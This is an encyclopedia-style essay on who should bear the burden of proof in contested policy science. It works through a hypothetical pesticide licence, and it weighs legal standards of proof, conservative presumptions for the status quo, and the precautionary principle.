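# Burden of proof in contested policy science: who must justify a change, and who must justify the status quo

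## What it means to bear a burden of proof

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim with reasons or evidence, or else lose the point. The idea is most familiar from law, where a judge has to find for somebody even when the evidence is unclear. People also invoke it in public disputes over unsettled science, such as whether to approve a chemical or a drug, cut emissions, or slow down a new technology. One side typically proposes a large change, the other urges caution, and each tends to say that the other must prove its case. Who bears the burden matters a good deal, because neither side can prove very much while the science is unsettled.

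Suppose a government must decide whether to license a new pesticide that would replace an older one. Farmers have sprayed the older product for decades. It breaks down within weeks, but it makes some of the farmworkers who handle it ill. The new product is much safer to handle, but it takes years to break down and builds up in soil and rivers. Its maker has laboratory studies on animals that found no serious harm. Critics have one small field study that found fewer insects in streams beside treated plots, a difference that chance could explain. No study has run for longer than two years. The maker correctly points out that nobody has shown the new product to be harmful, and the critics correctly point out that nobody has shown it to be safe.

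### Four questions

According to Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, people who bear the burden owe arguments or evidence for their position, and people who bear a heavier burden than their opponents owe better arguments or evidence. A government that wanted to apply this to the pesticide would have to settle who must show something, what they must show, how strongly they must show it, and what happens if nobody succeeds. Talk of "shifting the burden" tends to obscure most of these questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* similarly argues that whether a burden counts as reversed depends on where it lay before, so it is more useful to ask what somebody has to prove and with what kind of evidence.

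Even identifying who bears the burden is harder than it looks. According to a popular slogan, she who asserts must prove. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, distinguishes three readings of the slogan that would burden one side only. The burden falls on whoever opens the argument, whoever challenges an accepted practice or belief, or whoever makes a positive claim. The first two readings burden the pesticide's maker, who applied for a licence and wants to displace the product that farmers now use. The third burdens the critics, who claim that the new product damages streams. But if the dispute is reworded as one about whether the product is safe, the maker is the one making the positive claim.

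Another reason to place the burden on a particular party is that it has better access to the evidence. Dare and Kingsbury note that New Zealand makes taxpayers prove their income because taxpayers know the facts and keep the records. A pesticide maker likewise holds most of the test data. However, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument from access in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute between a disabled boy's parents and his school district over his education plan. The Court left the burden on the parents, partly because the statute already gave parents the right to see the records and obtain an independent evaluation. A government could similarly make the pesticide company open its files and leave the burden with the critics.

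The claim a party must prove can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence. The maker could probably show that its product poisons fewer farmworkers than the older one, but it could never show that the product will harm no stream anywhere. Proposals to place the burden on the maker usually require it to prove safety only up to some threshold. This threshold is the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be for a party to meet the burden. Critics of precautionary regulation sometimes assume that a maker who bears the burden must prove safety with absolute certainty, but the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls this a misconception.

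Two further terms, presumption and default, are often confused. A presumption is a position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it, a notion that later writers take largely from the nineteenth-century churchman Richard Whately. A default is what the government does if nobody meets the burden. The two usually agree, as when courts presume an accused person innocent and acquit if the prosecution fails, but they can differ. The government might presume the new pesticide hazardous, and so make its maker argue for it, but still let a few districts use it for three years under monitoring if the maker's case falls short, because the older pesticide is making people ill.

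Another default applies until the dispute is settled. In American special-education disputes like the Schaffers', the law keeps the child in the current placement until the proceedings end. The equivalent for the pesticide is the rule on what farmers may spray during the review. If the review takes six years, that rule keeps the older product in use for six more years, whoever wins.

US pesticide law splits the burden of proof between the two sides. Under *Title 40* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the US environmental rules, a party that wants to cancel a pesticide's registration (in effect its licence) must go first at the hearing and present an affirmative case. But the "ultimate burden of persuasion" rests with the proponent of the registration on every issue, so the proponent loses if the evidence leaves the judge undecided.

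### When the standard matters more than the party

*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (Gordon and Walton, 2010) sets out four standards of proof commonly used in law, from lowest to highest. A "scintilla" requires only a small amount of supporting evidence. A "preponderance" requires a case at least slightly stronger than the other side's. "Clear and convincing" evidence requires a wider margin, and proof "beyond reasonable doubt" also requires the other side's case to be very weak.

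The standard of proof can decide a lawsuit even when it is settled which party bears the burden. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay. The law required the employer to show that they were exempt as outside salesmen, and the Court had to decide only how strong that proof must be. The trial court had required clear and convincing evidence, and the employer lost. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a preponderance of the evidence was enough and sent the case back. It reasoned that the ordinary standard lets both parties "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion", whereas courts keep higher standards for special cases, such as when a government wants to take away someone's citizenship.

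The pesticide example illustrates the same point with numbers. Suppose the government's advisers read all the evidence and put the probability of serious damage to rivers at 30 percent. The results under five allocations of the burden of proof are as follows.

| Who must show | What, and how strongly | If that party fails | Result at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | Serious damage is more likely than not | Full licence | Full licence |
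| Maker | Serious damage is less likely than not | No licence | Full licence |
| Critics | Serious damage has at least a 10 percent chance | Full licence | No licence |
| Maker | At least a 95 percent chance of no serious damage | No licence | No licence |
| Maker | At least a 95 percent chance of no serious damage | Three-year trial in a few districts | Trial |

In this case, moving the burden from the critics to the maker does not change the outcome if the standard is "more likely than not". The maker does not get the licence if it must meet a 95 percent standard, or if the critics need only show a one-in-ten chance of damage. Under the 95 percent standard, a different default leads to a trial instead of a refusal.

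Let p be the probability that a product causes serious damage, and s the standard of proof. If critics bear the burden, the product is licensed unless p reaches s. If the maker bears it, the product is licensed only if 1 − p reaches s, meaning p is no higher than 1 − s. The two allocations therefore give different results only when p lies between 1 − s and s. At a standard of 50 percent, that band shrinks to a single point, an exact tie. At 95 percent, it runs from 5 to 95 percent, which covers nearly every dispute. Who bears the burden therefore matters most when the standard is high, as it tends to be when people demand proof in a scientific controversy.

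The evidence in a case is sometimes evenly balanced. In the Schaffers' case, an administrative law judge called the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the school district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents and remarked that very few cases would be so evenly balanced.

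The arithmetic is an idealisation, and Gordon and Walton would reject it. They argue against reading standards of proof as probabilities because the necessary statistics are seldom available and arguments for and against a claim are rarely independent. In their model, an audience gives each argument a weight, and clear and convincing evidence must exceed a minimum weight and beat the other side by a minimum margin. Unlike a single probability, this model can show when the evidence is too thin for either side to reach the minimum, as can happen with a pesticide that nobody has studied for more than two years. The default then applies.

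### False positives and false negatives

People usually set a standard of proof above or below the halfway mark because one kind of mistake seems worse than the other. A false positive is finding an effect that is not there, and a false negative is missing one that is. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* uses the example of antivirus software, which can flag a harmless program or let a malicious one through. With the pesticide, a false positive means that the government wrongly concludes the product damages rivers, and farmworkers needlessly go on falling ill from the older one. A false negative means that the government misses real damage, which continues for years even after a ban because the product is persistent.

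For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard for showing damage produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time. Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, describes the best-known attempt to quantify this trade-off, Blackstone's ratio, which holds that the law should accept ten false acquittals for every false conviction. The ratio can't be derived from the evidence because it expresses a moral judgment about which error is worse. A regulator who picks a standard for pesticides makes the same sort of judgment, even if no one states it. The regulator can't avoid error by declining to decide, since not deciding also seems to be an error, as Dei Vecchi observes of criminal courts.

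The direction of this trade is clearer than its size. The philosopher Larry Laudan has argued that the criminal standard lets off far more guilty people than Blackstone's ratio would allow. Dei Vecchi replies that Laudan has no adequate grounds for that claim, or for blaming the standard. Claims about how many harmful products a given rule lets through need the same caution.

### What is true, and what to do now

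Disputes in policy science often confuse the question of what is true with the question of what to do now. Burdens of proof are most clearly useful for answering the second. A court cannot wait until the truth comes out, and it often refuses to hear evidence that might help. The legal scholar Gaskins argues that burdens of proof "compensate" for the resulting ignorance, while *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), a review of Gaskins's work, prefers the word "uncertainty".

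Dare and Kingsbury argue that when the aim is truth, everyone owes reasons equally, apart from a few special cases. An uneven burden makes sense mainly where people care more about avoiding a particular mistake. A New Zealand court dismissed a marijuana charge against a man even though he had the drug in his pocket, because the police had searched him illegally. Courts that presume innocence act as if the accused were innocent, without necessarily believing it. Safety works similarly. If a handyman asks whether a borrowed ladder is sound, the lender has to show that it is, since "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls".

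Bodlović allows more room for privileged positions in inquiry. The claim that the Earth is a globe can be a presumption about what is true, because the evidence for it is overwhelming, while an accused person's innocence is a presumption about how to act. Someone who disputes that the Earth is a globe must give some reason, which Bodlović considers strictly less than a burden of proof, whereas a prosecutor must give an argument good enough to convict.

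The two questions can have different answers within one scientific dispute. In 1983 the Australian medical researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting a link between a bacterium and stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on excess acid. A controlled trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury argue that the acid theory held a protected position it should not have had. They concede, however, that the existing drugs healed about 95 percent of ulcers within weeks and had few side effects, while the first antibiotics had known side effects. A doctor could reasonably have believed Marshall and Warren and still wanted more evidence before changing a prescription.

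A toxicologist studying whether a new pesticide harms stream insects should conclude only what the evidence supports, which at present is little. A minister deciding whether to license the pesticide must also consider what happens if the toxicologist is wrong. Regulators already separate the scientific question from the practical one in some cases. For example, they commonly set an acceptable dose for humans by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They use this factor as a working assumption until they have better information, without believing that people are exactly a hundred times more sensitive than rats.

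### The burden at the outset and the duty to reply

*A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, by Prakken and Sartor, distinguishes the burden of persuasion from the tactical burden. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence, taken as a whole, does not meet the standard. The law assigns it, the judge or jury applies it at the end, and it does not move during the trial. The tactical burden is the pressure on a party who would probably lose if the argument stopped now, and it can move. People in an argument often announce that the burden has shifted to the other side, but on this account they are usually confusing the two.

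Their example is a murder trial. The prosecution offers evidence of a killing and of intent. The defendant produces some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution has to answer it or risk an acquittal. If the prosecution answers well, the defendant is again under pressure to respond. Throughout, the prosecution bears the burden of persuasion, which includes showing that the killing was not self-defence. The defendant's only formal duty is to produce enough evidence to make self-defence an issue in the trial, which lawyers call the burden of production.

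Suppose, likewise, that the pesticide's maker bears the burden of persuasion. It submits its animal studies. The critics would now probably lose if they didn't reply, so they submit their field study of stream insects. The maker replies with a larger survey that finds no decline. The duty to reply has passed back and forth, but if the government is still in doubt at the end, the maker loses. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster make a related distinction in *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, between needing enough evidence for a belief and having to argue for it in a discussion.

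When one side fails to meet its burden of proof, the other side often claims this proves more than it does. According to Prakken and Sartor, the failure means only that the evidence has not convinced a rational judge that the claim is true, and the judge need not think it false. If a pesticide's maker has to prove it safe and fails, the government has not found it dangerous, and if critics have to prove it dangerous and fail, the government has not found it safe.

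### Four rival answers

Who, then, should have to justify what? Four answers compete, and each treats the pesticide differently.

- On the presumption for the status quo, whoever proposes a change must justify it, so the maker must show that the new pesticide deserves to displace the older one, and farmers keep the older one if the maker fails.
- On the risk-creator rule, which is close to some versions of the precautionary principle (a family of principles that allow or require protective action before science has established harm), whoever would impose a risk on others must show that it is acceptable, so the maker must answer for the rivers and the people who depend on them.
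- On the presumption of liberty, whoever would restrict what people may do must justify the restriction, so the government must give good grounds for stopping a willing company from selling to willing farmers.
- On the weighing view, no side bears a general burden, and the government should compare the expected costs and benefits of each option, counting sick farmworkers and damaged rivers alike.

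## The case that whoever proposes a change must justify it

Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836) gave the presumption for the status quo its classic form. Whately borrowed the idea from law and applied it to public debate. Later writers have defended much the same conclusion with quite different arguments. The choice of argument matters because some arguments would protect any existing arrangement, while others would protect only those that are old, well tested or valuable.

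### Whately's occupied ground

Whately describes a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground" and denies that it makes a position probably true. Presuming a prisoner innocent does not mean believing it, or the court would have to release the prisoner at once. It also does not mean that most people who come to trial are innocent. Similarly, the occupant of a house may or may not be its rightful owner, but nobody may disturb them until a claimant establishes a better right.

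The side without the burden of proof also has a tactical advantage, which Whately compares to holding a fortress. Troops who could easily defend a fortress may lose if they march out to fight in the open. Whately likewise advises someone who faces a baseless accusation to deny it and demand proof, because trying to prove their innocence may produce a weak-looking case and attract suspicion.

Whately then extends the presumption to "every existing institution". He is willing to suppose that most institutions could be improved, but he still places the burden on whoever proposes the alteration, because "a change is not a good in itself". The critic should show both that an institution has a fault and that a change for the better is possible. The maker of the new pesticide must therefore show that the older product makes farmworkers ill and also that farmers would do better to switch, taking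 into account the effects on rivers.

Whately's premise that a change is not a good in itself is a weak reason for a general rule, because staying the same is not a good in itself either. The premise shows that a reformer needs some reason, but any reason that makes the case for change stronger than the case against it would do. It supports keeping the existing arrangement when the two sides are exactly even, as the administrative law judge found them in the Schaffers' case. It does not support a high standard of proof, and who bears the burden matters little when the standard is "more likely than not".

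The argument is thin, but it favours the status quo as such, whatever its age or quality. Whately says that the presumption was against Christianity when it was new and is in its favour now that it is established. The leaders of the Reformation had to justify everything they changed but nothing they left alone. In a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, both sides have the presumption, because each is entitled to remain in their own church until they find a reason to leave. By the same logic, if a neighbouring country already sprayed the new pesticide, its government could presume in favour of it while ours presumed in favour of the older one. Whately could accept this, since he never took a presumption as evidence of which side is right, but a regulator could not use such a presumption to find out which pesticide is better.

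In *The Ordinary Practice Of Presuming And Presumption* (2002), the rhetoric scholar Kauffeld objects that Whately never explains what warrants a presumption. Legal rules specify the grounds on which a court must presume something. Outside the courts, Whately appeals to fairness, eminent authority, the agreement of a council and the first appearance of truth, but he doesn't say what these have in common. Kauffeld also denies that a burden on one side implies a presumption on the other. Students who have to defend a thesis in an essay bear a burden of proof, though nobody presumes that the thesis is false. So reformers may well owe us reasons even if there is no presumption in favour of the existing arrangement.

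Whately's lack of a general theory of presumption matters most when two presumptions conflict. Kauffeld gives the example of an established national ban on testing nuclear weapons. On Whately's view, people may presume that the ban is satisfactory because it is existing policy. But the ban is also a restriction, and Whately holds that a separate presumption against restrictions can shift the burden of proof back to the ban's defenders. He lets the second presumption override the first without explaining why it should be stronger. A defender of Whately could reply that he needs no general theory because he gives a reason for presuming in favour of existing institutions. He does give one, but it is thin, and the later arguments can be read as attempts to find a better one.

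### Certain loss against possible gain

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued in his 1956 essay *On Being Conservative* that whoever proposes a change must justify it. Pollack's *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* reproduces the central passage.

1. Every improvement involves change, and change disrupts things that people already use and enjoy.
2. The total change is always more extensive than the change the reformer designed, and nobody can foresee all of it.
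3. Innovation therefore brings certain loss and only possible gain.
4. So the would-be innovator must show that the change can be expected to be beneficial on the whole.

The third step is the weak one. A certain loss can be tiny, and a possible gain can be large and very likely. Farmers who switched pesticides would certainly lose some time learning to use the new one, but that hardly settles whether they should switch. Keeping things as they are brings certain losses too, since the older product will make more farmworkers ill next season. Oakeshott also concedes that the unplanned effects of a change may turn out better than the planned ones. Unless there is reason to expect unplanned effects to be bad more often than good, our inability to foresee them all doesn't favour either side.

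Oakeshott was also describing a temperament. His essay, as quoted in Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher*, says that to be conservative is to prefer "the familiar to the unknown" and to feel the grief of loss more acutely than the excitement of novelty. People with this temperament have good reason to expect a strong case from anyone proposing a change. A farmworker who falls ill every summer may not share that temperament at all, and a rule for public disputes has to be acceptable to both.

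The passage is more persuasive about which changes deserve the most suspicion. Oakeshott prefers a change that corrects a specific defect to one that aims at general improvement or perfection. He also prefers small changes to large ones, and a slow pace that lets people observe the consequences and adjust. The new pesticide does well on the first test because it corrects a specific defect in the old one, but it does badly on the last. It takes years to break down, so by the time anyone observed damage to the rivers, it would be too late to adjust much. On this reading, the burden of proof grows with the size and permanence of a change, and there is hardly any burden for a small trial that the government can stop.

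### Knowledge that nobody can state

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who opposed the French Revolution, and the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek offer a reason to expect unplanned effects to be bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, Burke held that institutions carry a practical wisdom that people pass down but mostly cannot put into words. Hayek similarly valued local and untheoretical knowledge, and defended free markets partly for that reason. Many people have lived under an old arrangement and corrected its faults as they noticed them, so what survives has passed more tests than any plan could. If a reformer can't see what the arrangement is for, that is only weak evidence that it does nothing. And if it does more than anyone can list, the unplanned effects of a large change are more likely to be harmful than helpful.

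O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, bases this argument on two principles. The "knowledge principle" is that data and theories about society are highly uncertain. O'Hara points out that this is not enough by itself, because a policy with uncertain effects may turn out better than expected. The second, the "change principle", is that people typically undervalue the current state of society. Both principles are needed to place the burden on the innovator. They also imply that change should come in small steps, reversible where possible, with each step evaluated before the next.

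The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people who propose changes undervalue what already exists. In an earlier paper, *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind* (2014), O'Hara argued that ideologues judge a society by how far it falls short of one chosen end, and so miss what else it does well. That seems plausible for the French revolutionaries whom Burke had in mind, but less so for a reformer who has worked inside an institution for twenty years, or for people whom the institution harms. People can also make the opposite mistake, since experiments on status quo bias suggest that they often favour an option merely because it is the current one.

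Unlike Whately's argument, this one protects only arrangements that are old enough to have met trouble, and only if people could notice the trouble and respond to it. A regulation that a ministry issued last year has not yet been tested in this way. Even decades of use reveal only the harms that people would notice. Farmers know a good deal about how the older pesticide affects crops and which handlers it makes ill, but they would probably not have noticed a slight rise in a disease that takes thirty years to develop. Burke himself thought some change was necessary, arguing that a state without "the means of some change" lacks the means of its own conservation.

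G. K. Chesterton gave a related argument its most quoted form. *Taking a Fence Down*, from the Society of G.K. Chesterton, traces it to his 1929 book *The Thing*. One reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may get permission to destroy the fence only after working out what it is for.

Chesterton requires reformers to investigate why an institution exists, but once they have done so, nothing in his passage holds them to a higher standard of argument than the fence's defenders. In the longer version that Muehlenberg (2022) reproduces in *On Chesterton's Fence*, he adds that reformers who know what an institution was for may judge that its purposes were bad, that they have become bad, or that it no longer serves them. His example is Joan of Arc, who knew why women wore skirts and so was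 especially justified in not wearing one. What reformers find may even help their case. Chesterton urges caution because some person once thought the fence would be "a good thing for somebody", but that somebody may have been a landowner who wanted to keep the villagers off their common.

Chesterton's rule also fits poorly with the arguments of Burke and Hayek. Someone built the fence for a purpose that a reformer can look up. But if nobody designed a custom, or everyone has forgotten the reasons for it, no reformer can say what it is for, and a strict reading of the rule would keep it forever. A usable version would require a reasonable search for the custom's purpose, then allow small changes that people can reverse if they later discover it.

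The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that much of this reasoning was fallacious. *The Book of Fallacies* (1824) catalogues arguments that politicians used to block measures without discussing their merits, and three of them bear on the presumption for the status quo. Bentham replied to the objection of "no innovation" that every established institution was once an innovation, so the objection would have condemned all of them. He replied to appeals to "the wisdom of our ancestors" that earlier generations had less experience than later ones, so if age brings wisdom, the present generation should be wiser. He also attacked the advice to wait for a better time, which opponents can repeat whenever anyone proposes a measure.

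Whately can answer the first attack, because he asks reformers for a reason without claiming that new things are bad. Burke's defenders can answer the second by saying that a custom's wisdom comes from the later generations who tried it out and adjusted it, not from clever ancestors. But if that testing counts, so does recent evidence that an institution is failing, and the present generation has more evidence than any before it. The attack on delay is harder to answer. Whately, Oakeshott and Burke do not say how much evidence is enough, so a reformer's opponents can always ask for another year of it.

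### Why an uncertain reform can be worse than its average

Economists have tried to justify the presumption against change without appealing to hidden wisdom. Brennan and Hamlin (2004), in *Analytic Conservatism*, treat a bias in favour of the status quo as a key part of the conservative disposition. Taylor (2013) explains in *Analytic radicalism* that they justify this bias with concave value functions, in which each further step away from the ideal lowers value more than the step before. A bad surprise therefore lowers value more than an equally large good surprise raises it.

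A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a society d steps from its ideal has a value of 100 − d². It is now 5 steps away, so its value is 75. A reform is equally likely to leave it 1 step away or 9 steps away. The average distance after the reform is still 5 steps, but the average value falls to 59.

| Option | Distance from the ideal | Value of each outcome | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
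| Stable status quo | 5 for certain | 75 | 75 |
| Reform | 1 or 9, equally likely | 99 or 19 | 59 |
| Status quo that may drift | 3 or 7, equally likely | 91 or 51 | 71 |
| Reform with an exit worth 70 | 1 or 9, equally likely | 99 or 70 | 84.5 |

If every step mattered equally, the reform and the stable status quo would have the same expected value. The curve raises the decision threshold, the probability of success above which the reform has the better expected outcome, from 50 to 70 percent. At 70 percent, the reform matches the status quo, because 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 19 = 75. This burden is more precise than the others, and it applies even to a reformer who is informed and careful.

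This argument, however, is against uncertainty, which can also affect the status quo. In the third row of the table, the existing arrangement is itself unstable, and its average value falls from 75 to 71. A reform that reliably held society at 5 steps would then be better. The status quo has the advantage only when people can predict its results better than those of the reform, which is often but not always the case.

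The fourth row gives a version of Taylor's reply to Brennan and Hamlin, which supposes that people can leave for another jurisdiction if their own declines. Leaving limits their losses, and Taylor shows that this can reverse the argument and justify a radical disposition to reform. In the example, if people can move to a neighbouring region worth 70 when the reform fails, the reform comfortably beats the status quo. Being able to undo a failed reform easily would have a similar effect. In the pesticide case, it is therefore very important that nobody could remove the product from the rivers for years and that the insects couldn't leave.

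The shape of the curve is open to dispute. O'Hara's account of Brennan and Hamlin contrasts the conservative with an ideologue, for whom a society's value drops steeply as soon as it departs from the ideal, so that anything less is unlikely to be acceptable. Such a person might assign 90 points to a society one step from the ideal, 20 to the status quo at five steps, and 10 to a society nine steps away. An even gamble between one step and nine is then worth 50 on average, compared with 20 for the status quo. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about who needs to show more, because they disagree about how bad the present is compared with the worst that might follow.

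### Valuing what already exists

The arguments after Whately's all rely on uncertainty, but the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards existing things that would survive even if everyone knew that the replacement was better. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate it with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its irreplaceable material to carve an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful, Cohen's view implies that he should still have left the *David* alone. People who would always trade a valuable thing for a slightly better one treat it as a mere container for value and fail to value the thing itself. Cohen called the extra value of the thing itself "particular value". He also recognised "personal value", which a thing has through its relation to somebody, as a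 wedding dress does for the bride.

Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can justify a replacement despite this bias, though people should still regret what they lost. In a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader (2013) says people should make the replacement only if y − x > Δ(x), where x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement and Δ(x) is the extra weight x has because it exists. If the *David* is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20, the *Eve* must be worth more than 120.

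Bader doubts that this works, because the *Eve* will have extra weight of its own once it exists. Suppose it is worth 110 and the extra weight is 20. Before the exchange, people should refuse it, because 110 is less than the 120 they already have. Afterward, they will have something worth 130, and should be glad that somebody ignored the rule. Bader also argues that if existing good things get a bonus, existing bad things might by symmetry get a penalty. People would then have reason to replace a bad thing with a slightly worse one, and to keep doing so until the result was miserable. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status that people must respect than to give them extra weight.

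Pugh and colleagues suggest that the intuition comes mostly from our shared history with a thing. If Michelangelo had finished the *Eve* a moment ago and wanted to replace it with something better, few people would object, although the *Eve* already existed. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that the cases Cohen used don't favour his thesis over ordinary views of value, though a different case may. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and justified attachment*, traces the bias to people's attachments, which are painful to sever. On that view, there is reason to preserve even objects of roughly neutral value if somebody is attached to them.

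None of these versions supports a general presumption for the status quo. Cohen's gives a reason to protect existing valuable things, and Quigley's gives a reason to protect things that people are attached to. In the pesticide dispute, the status quo includes both the older pesticide and the streams with their insects. Farmers have used the older pesticide for decades, but presumably few cherish it. The streams and their insects are valuable, so Cohen's argument gives a reason to protect them from either pesticide. That reason would be the same if the new pesticide had been in use for years and a critic proposed withdrawing it.

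### Unjust institutions

The most serious objection to the presumption is that many long-lived institutions were unjust. Slavery was old, and a rule that protects existing institutions would have put the burden of proof on the enslaved and their allies. Unjust institutions often survive because they benefit people who have the power to keep them, so age is weak evidence that an institution is good. The people they harm usually have the least money and standing to make a case, and the harm continues while people argue. James Mill, an ally of Bentham's, accused Burke of wanting to protect everything "not because it was good, but, because it existed".

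Defenders can reply that a sufficient reason overrides the presumption, and that the reasons against slavery were overwhelming. That is true, but Whately's second requirement would still let a slaveholder admit the suffering and demand proof that abolition would not ruin the colony. The reply works only if the standard for that proof falls as the wrong gets worse.

O'Hara's version of the argument allows for this. Comparing Syria in 2016 with Luxembourg, O'Hara says that a conservative may welcome radical change in a place like Syria, where people have little to lose. The innovator still bears the burden of proof there, but it is much easier to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Mill's complaint is effective only against a conservatism that would preserve whatever runs reasonably well by local standards, not against one that protects only living traditions able to reform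 themselves gradually. Cohen's bias also avoids the objection because it covers only what is valuable, and Chesterton's reformer may condemn an institution after learning its purpose.

With these replies, the presumption no longer protects slavery, but it is less useful for deciding who must make their case first. Deciding how much a reformer must prove requires first judging how good the institution is, which may be what the two sides dispute. This matters less when both sides agree on the institution's faults. In the pesticide case, both sides can accept that the older product makes farmworkers ill, and that alone should reduce what the new product's maker has to show. How far to reduce it depends on the damage the new product might do to rivers, and on whether the people downstream ever agreed to bear that risk.

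## The case that whoever creates a risk must justify it

The people who live along the rivers never asked for a new pesticide, and most of them would gain nothing from it. The risk-creator rule requires whoever would impose a risk on people like them to show that it is acceptable, whether the risk is new or old. For a new pesticide, this rule and the presumption for the status quo both put the burden of proof on the maker, but they differ over products already on sale. If farmers had used the new pesticide for twenty years and critics wanted the government to withdraw it, the presumption for the status quo would put the burden on the critics, while the risk-creator rule would keep it on the maker. The risk-creator rule would also require the maker of the older pesticide to justify the illness it causes, however long farmers have sprayed it.

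### Rio and Wingspread

People mostly argue about this rule under the name of the precautionary principle, and two well-known wordings of that principle differ a good deal. One is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. The other comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. SEHN published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

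| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats count | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| What follows | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Precautionary measures should be taken |
| Limit on cost | Measures must be cost-effective | None stated |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |
| Procedure | None stated | Open and democratic, with a full range of alternatives examined |

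If a minister is deciding whether to license a new pesticide and a study of its effects on streams is inconclusive, the Rio Declaration bars the minister from rejecting limits on the pesticide merely because of that uncertainty. The minister could still license it for another reason, such as farmworkers' health. The declaration does not specify who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas under the Wingspread Statement the maker loses.

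Some critics call the Rio wording trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before acting. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that opponents of regulation have often cited the lack of irrefutable proof, even when there was some evidence of harm. The wording also counts against decision methods that cannot proceed without numerical probabilities.

The legal scholar Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a rule close to Wingspread's but limits it to serious threats, because bans and warning labels can be expensive and he does not want governments to impose them for trivial dangers. Under his rule, an activity that seriously threatens health or the environment is regulated by default, even if the science is uncertain, and the proponent bears the burden of overcoming that default. The default can be a ban,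 a warning label, or a limit on where people may use the product. Somebody has to decide whether the proponent has met the burden, so in practice the rule usually takes the form of a licensing system.

### Risks that people did not choose

In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued from fairness that when a regulator can't avoid both kinds of error, it should generally prefer the one that costs producers money to the one that harms the public. Producers gain most from a product and know most about it. The public usually bears the risk without having agreed to it, and money can't make up for some of the harms.

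Sachs makes a similar distinction between risks that people accept and risks that others impose on them. Skydivers and surgical patients know roughly what they are agreeing to, and they can sue if someone is careless. A person who swallows traces of an industrial chemical usually doesn't know that the exposure happened, how dangerous it is or which company made the product. Neither consent nor lawsuits protect that person very well, which is a reason to require the company to justify the risk beforehand.

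Fairness also explains why a net benefit may not be enough to justify a risk. Suppose the new pesticide would earn farmers 10 million a year and cost people downstream 6 million in lost fishing. The net gain is 4 million, but the people downstream bear a loss so that farmers can profit. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises standard risk analysis for adding up costs and benefits without regard to who gets them.

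By itself, though, this is an argument for treating the people downstream properly, and moving the burden of proof is only one way to do that. The maker could instead deposit money to compensate them if the fishing declines. Compensation works less well for deaths, for irreparable damage, or when the company would go bankrupt before paying, so the case for requiring proof in advance is strongest in these situations.

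The argument also becomes harder to apply when refusing a product leaves other people with a risk they didn't choose. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that if one course of action might plausibly violate people's basic rights and another would not, we should choose the second, however unlikely the violation. He applies this to climate change because he thinks rich countries can cut emissions without anyone losing a basic right. The pesticide case has no such option if the only choice is whether to license the product. A refusal protects the people downstream but leaves farmworkers ill, and few of them could easily find other work.

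### What producers know, and what they would rather not find out

One argument for placing the burden on the maker is that it has the test data. Sachs and the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, whose 2007 paper the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, add that who bears the burden affects how much data there is.

Suppose, for example, that the new pesticide would earn its maker 50 million, a proper study of its effects on rivers would cost 2 million, and the maker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the study would find enough harm to end sales. If critics bear the burden, the maker can sell without a study and expects to earn 50 million. With the study, it expects 0.9 × 50 − 2 = 43 million, so it does better by skipping the study. If the maker bears the burden, it earns nothing without the study, so it does better by running it.

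The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the first result "strategic ignorance". Sachs argues that the threat of lawsuits can make this ignorance worse, because injured people could use a company's own research against it in court. He blames this incentive for the state of American chemical regulation in 2011, when the government had basic toxicity data on only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had put on the market.

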